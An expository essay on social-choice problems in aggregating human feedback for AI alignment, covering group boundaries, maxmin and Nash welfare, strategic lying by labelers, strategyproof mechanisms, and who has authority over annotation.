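Even with perfect data, a developer must decide who belongs to which group before applying a fairness rule. In the example, everyone in group A values the compromise *c* at 0.6. Suppose instead that 0.6 is only A's average. Most of A's members, who make up 60% of the population, value *c* at 0.7, while A's other members, hardliners who make up 10% of the population, value it at 0. The table shows how the chosen policy depends on where the developer draws the group boundaries.

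| Groups | Maxmin | Size-weighted Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| everyone together | always *a* | always *a* |
| A and B | always *c* | *a* 25%, *c* 75% |
| two random halves of A, and B | always *c* | *a* 25%, *c* 75% |
| A's moderates, A's hardliners, and B | *a* 50%, *b* 50% | *a* 38%, *c* 62% |

Splitting A at random changes neither the minimum utility nor the weighted product, because both halves have the same average utility $U$ and $U^{0.35} \times U^{0.35} = U^{0.7}$. Rules that give every group equal weight are less robust. The plain product of A's and B's utilities is highest when the model always answers *c*, but if the developer splits A into five similar groups, the product is highest when the model answers *c* only 42% of the time. The consensus score in Anthropic's public constitution project was also a plain product, so its results depended partly on how many opinion groups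 the software found.

Separating the hardliners from the moderates matters much more. The maxmin policy now answers *a* or *b* with equal probability, which gives everybody 0.5. Compared with always answering *c*, this is better for 10% of the population and worse for the other 90%. The Nash-optimal policy changes less, and the size of the change depends on the number of hardliners. If they were 1% of the population and A's average were still 0.6, the maxmin policy would be the same, but the Nash-optimal policy would answer *c* 73% of the time.

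Merging groups hides differences in how their members fare. If the developer treats the whole population as one group, both rules maximise the average, and B gets nothing. Similarly, always answering *c* satisfies the maxmin rule for A and B but gives the hardliners nothing, because the rule protects only A's average.

A developer could treat each person as a separate group. This works well with Nash welfare, because one person with unusual preferences has little effect on it, but under maxmin the person who is hardest to please determines the policy. Most people also give too little feedback for a reliable estimate of their utilities. Clustering annotators by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, is a compromise.

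### How much the choice of group changes a model

Developers often use demographic groups instead, and these can contain a lot of disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers from an unfiltered chatbot to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Within the groups compared, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

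Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. They also varied the technical set-up. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

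| Comparison | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative feedback | emotional awareness | +4.9 |
| White instead of Black feedback | emotional awareness | +4.6 |
| Women's instead of men's feedback | toxicity | −3.5 |
| Five-point instead of two-point scale | toxicity | −4.4 |
| All ratings instead of the majority's rating | toxicity | −8.4 |

Replacing the majority's rating with all the ratings reduced toxicity more than twice as much as replacing men's feedback with women's. The extra data from keeping every rating probably doesn't explain this, because averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well. Training only on answers that all raters agreed on barely reduced toxicity, but it also discarded about 85% of the answers.

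The study shows that the choice of group changes a model's behaviour, but not that any group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. If Black participants already found the original answers more emotionally aware, their ratings gave the model trained on them less to correct, which could explain its lower score. A developer who chose the feedback that produced the highest scores would favour groups whose standards resemble GPT-4o-mini's.

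### How groups can gain by lying

Groups that know how a developer will combine their answers may do better by misreporting them. Raw utilities are the easiest to exploit. If B multiplies all its utilities by four, always answering *b* has the highest average. Rescaling each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, but a group can still lie about how much it values the compromise.

| Rule | Lie | Policy if honest | Policy after the lie | Liar's true utility | Other group's utility |
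|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | B values *c* at 1 | always *a* | always *c* | 0 → 0.60 | 1 → 0.60 |
| Maxmin | B values *c* at 0.5 | always *c* | *b* 9%, *c* 91% | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.55 |
| Nash welfare | A values *c* at 0.5 | *a* 25%, *c* 75% | *a* 40%, *c* 60% | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.45 → 0.36 |

Under averaging, B exaggerates how much it likes the compromise *c*, because *c* is the best result it can hope for. Under maxmin, B understates how much it likes *c* so that it looks worse off.

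The Nash case is easy to work through. If A reports a value of $v$ for *c*, where $v$ is between 0.4 and 0.7, the Nash-optimal policy answers *c* with probability

$$p_c = \frac{0.3}{1-v}$$

so A gets more of its favourite answer by claiming to dislike the compromise. It does best by reporting just over 0.4, which raises its true utility to almost 0.80 and lowers B's to just over 0.30. If A goes below 0.4, the policy abandons *c* and answers *a* 70% of the time and *b* 30%. A is then back at 0.70, the utility it would have had by telling the truth.

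B still gets its proportional share of 0.3 after any of these lies, because the proof that Nash welfare guarantees B this share uses only B's own utilities. The guarantee therefore holds whatever A reports, as long as B reports honestly.

People can also lie in simple comparisons, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that RLHF's implicit Borda scoring gives them a reason to. If B's members falsely say they prefer *c* to *b*, their favourite, the Borda score of *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.65, still below *a*'s 0.7. But if B were more than a third of the population, *c* would win, and the lie would raise B's utility from 0 to 0.6.

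*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelers can also manipulate two published methods for handling diverse feedback, MaxMin-RLHF and the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues. In one example, two labelers each care about a different feature of a response. One response scores 1/2 on both features, and the other scores 3/4 on the first feature and 0 on the second. If both labelers report honestly, the first response wins by a total of 1 to 3/4. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, the two labelers' weights on that feature cancel out. The second response then wins, and the first labeler's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In the worst case, a single dishonest labeler can destroy almost all the welfare that the pessimistic method could have achieved.

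Standard checks may miss such lies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, deliberately corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, but the usual accuracy score barely changed.

### What truthfulness costs

A rule is **strategyproof** if nobody can gain by lying. One way to prevent such gains is to charge people for their influence. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies labelers who report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. In its example, one labeler gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone assigns to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the first answer gets 1/3. If the first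 labeler falsely reports 13/15, the answer gets 0.6, which is that labeler's honest probability.

Their remedy adapts a standard method from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Write $P_j$ for labeler $j$'s report, $\hat P$ for the combined result and $d$ for a measure of distance between opinions. The rule chooses the $\hat P$ with the smallest total distance from the reports, and labeler $i$ pays

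$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,\hat P) - \min_p \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,p)$$

This is how much worse the result is for everyone else because $i$ took part. Labeler $i$ can't affect the second term, so $i$ wants a result that minimises the distance from $i$'s true opinion plus the distances from everyone else's reports. The rule minimises exactly that sum if $i$ tells the truth, so $i$ can't gain by lying.

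Labelers then answer truthfully without reducing welfare, but they must pay. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax them or an AI company could adjust their pay. Labelers with unusual opinions usually change the result most and would therefore pay most, which is awkward for a scheme meant to include minorities. The proof also assumes that everyone values money the same relative to the result. A rich labeler who hardly notices the charge could still gain by exaggerating.

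Without payments, ensuring that labelers answer truthfully can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns the problem into an election and applies a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

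Random dictatorship, a lottery over such rules, shows where $1/k$ comes from. Suppose each of the $k$ labelers has a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise response is worth almost 1 to all of them. Random dictatorship picks each labeler's favourite with probability $1/k$, so average welfare is $1/k$ instead of almost 1.

Stronger assumptions reduce the loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a reward to each labeler's data and taking the median of the labelers' weights on each feature. A labeler whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per labeler. This bound requires that the model can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for text because more detailed answers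 are usually longer. It also requires each labeler's comparisons to cover everything the model might do, because a lie could push the model towards any policy.

The median policy approaches the highest average welfare as the number of labelers and comparisons grows, but only if the median of people's weights is close to their mean. If 51% of people slightly favour more detail (a weight of 0.1) and 49% strongly oppose it (a weight of −1), the median weight is positive but the mean is negative. The median also gives a group like B no influence on a feature where the other 70% agree.

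Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find more strategyproof rules by considering a model that chooses between two responses to each prompt. If $p$ is its probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ and $\phi$ lists a response's features, the model's impact is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))\big]$$

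When each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, their gain over a coin toss is the sum of the entries in $\psi$ with the same weights. Under *voting by issues*, people vote on each pair of responses, and more votes for a response can never make it less likely to be chosen. Nobody gains by lying, because votes don't record how strongly people feel and a false vote can never make the response they prefer more likely.

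Ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule when annotators are consistent and the model faces the same mix of pairs as they did. This is compatible with the Borda example, because in this setting B's lie would only make the model give *c* even though B prefers *b*. Lying about *b* and *c* helps B when the developer instead uses the learned reward to pick the best of many responses.

Random dictatorship has no worst-case welfare guarantee in this setting either, since a small group may care a lot about something that the majority slightly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues saw no such extreme pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found only limited welfare losses.

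Some guarantees limit the gain from lying without eliminating it. With the proportional method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, a group that cares only about how often its favourite appears does best by naming it honestly, although the group may still lie about the other responses. Truth-telling is easier to secure with fewer parties. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that, in its model of repeated curation, neither of two parties can gain by misreporting.

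How much strategic answering matters depends on who gives the feedback. A person paid to label a few dozen comparisons has little influence and little reason to lie, while an organised campaign in a public consultation has more of both.

### When annotators are owed fairness

The fairness guarantees assume that annotators, or the people they represent, have some right to influence the AI system. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether they do depends on the annotators' role. On the **extension** model, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time for. On the **evidence** model, their answers are evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks. On the **authority** model, they help decide what the system should do because they represent the public.

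| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | Fairness between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the designers would | error | not owed |
| Evidence about facts | people with relevant knowledge | usually error | not owed |
| Evidence about a community | a representative sample | what the developer wants to measure | owed only in the sense of accurate representation |
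| Authority | a random, representative sample | a conflict to settle | owed |

Suppose 70% of annotators think one dose of a medicine is safe, and 30% think a higher dose is. Giving the higher dose 30% of the time would give each group proportional influence, but it might kill someone. The developer should find out which dose is safe and give more weight to annotators who know.

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's early work on InstructGPT, one of the first chat-style models trained by RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotator applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A group that complained of being underrepresented among the annotators would be misunderstanding the annotators' job, but it could still object that the designers had kept the decision for themselves.

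Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority. A random, representative group could have some authority, somewhat like a small legislature, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. But that authority wouldn't determine which guarantee the group is owed. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point, especially when people vote on many issues and the losers on one can win on another. The argument for majority rule, like the similar one for average welfare, is much weaker if the same people always lose.

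A developer can't consistently claim public authority for a model while removing annotators who disagree with the designers. Coyne warns that such a developer may appear to have passed responsibility to the public while keeping most of the control.

Coyne therefore recommends separate feedback processes for different questions. Designers could decide the AI's tone, knowledgeable people could judge facts, and a representative sample could show what a community finds offensive. A body with real authority could decide how the AI handles political controversy. But people also disagree about which questions are political. Coyne raises a similar problem about conflicts between values and suggests asking which of the three models should settle them, but someone still has to make that choice.

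### Preferences, claims and principles

Even where people have a right to decide, their preferences may be the wrong thing to aggregate. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their choices from those they would ideally have, and both from their interests and values. He argues that theorists should focus less on finding the true principles than on finding fair ones that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs.

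Gabriel and Keeling's 2025 article *A matter of principle?* describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Claims and preferences can call for different treatment. A member of B who simply likes *b* has a preference. If the same person argues that a model used by everyone shouldn't present one side of a moral dispute as settled, that is a claim, and members of A can judge it without sharing B's view of the dispute. To aggregate claims, a developer would have to ask people for their reasons, because comparisons of responses don't record them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) likewise proposes grounding alignment principles in people's reasons and values.

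Wu's research gives another reason to distrust recorded preferences. People failed to notice 91% of the time when Wu secretly swapped their choices between unfamiliar texts. But people may care little about two unfamiliar texts and still have firm views about abortion, so the finding is a stronger objection to treating every label as a considered wish than to asking people what they want.

Principles don't remove the need for aggregation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied in a particular case. He cites evidence that principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial share of preference labels. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators' discretion over which principle takes priority to a judge's, and argues that current methods give annotators too much discretion without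 scrutiny. If groups A and B agree that a model should be honest and kind but disagree about which matters more, the developer still has to decide how much influence each group gets.

### Demands about other people

Guarantees for minorities protect people regardless of what they want. Suppose 10% of the population values only answers that insult some other group, while everyone else wants the same polite answer and hates the insult. The maxmin policy gives the insulting answer half the time. Random dictatorship and Nash welfare give it 10% of the time, which matches the minority's share of the population. Average welfare and majority rule avoid the insult, but only because few people want it.

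Even people who defend the average have wanted to exclude some preferences. Harsanyi left out malicious ones such as sadism and envy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a fair utilitarian calculation should also ignore what he called external preferences, which concern how other people should live. Suppose A and B can get different answers, and each member of A places a value of $v$ on B getting *a* instead of *b*. Average welfare then favours giving *a* to B whenever $0.7v > 0.3$, or $v$ is above about 0.43, so A's preferences would determine B's answer even though A's own answer stays the same.

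But some preferences about other people are worth keeping. Members of A may want the model to refuse to help a stalker, even though none of them is the victim. Defenders of the filter can reply that the victim's own interests already count against helping. That reply works if the data include the victims' preferences, but children and people in other countries may be missing, and then a stranger's concern may be the only sign of the harm.

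Filtering out each group's preferences about the other's answers can also overrule both groups. If each group minds enough when the other gets its favourite answer, both prefer a shared compromise to separate answers, but a developer who ignores those preferences would still choose separate answers. The economist Amartya Sen proved a general version of this conflict in 1970, showing that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide some private matter for themselves.

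The main objection to filtering is that it gives power to whoever defines "objectionable". Participants in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed about what was toxic, with men and women differing on average, so a toxicity filter based on one group's ratings favors that group's judgment. A majority could also use the filter to silence a minority it merely dislikes. Supporters can answer that not filtering isn't neutral either, since the people whom the model insults bear the consequences.

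A developer who sets a limit on harm still has to decide whose disappointment counts as harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while ensuring that nobody is worse off than if the model chose at random. In their data on chatbot answers, such limits protected people whom other rules left worse off than random choice, though average welfare was lower. But the limit also protects people who want to see others insulted. If the model can only choose between an insult and a polite answer, and people disagree about which they want, it has to insult people exactly half the time, because any other frequency leaves one side worse off than a coin toss.

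A filter does less damage if it removes responses instead of people. If the developer rules out insults but keeps everyone's feedback, the 10% who wanted insults still influence the model on other questions, which they couldn't do if they were removed as annotators. Publishing the excluded responses, with reasons, also lets group B object if its favourite answer is among them.
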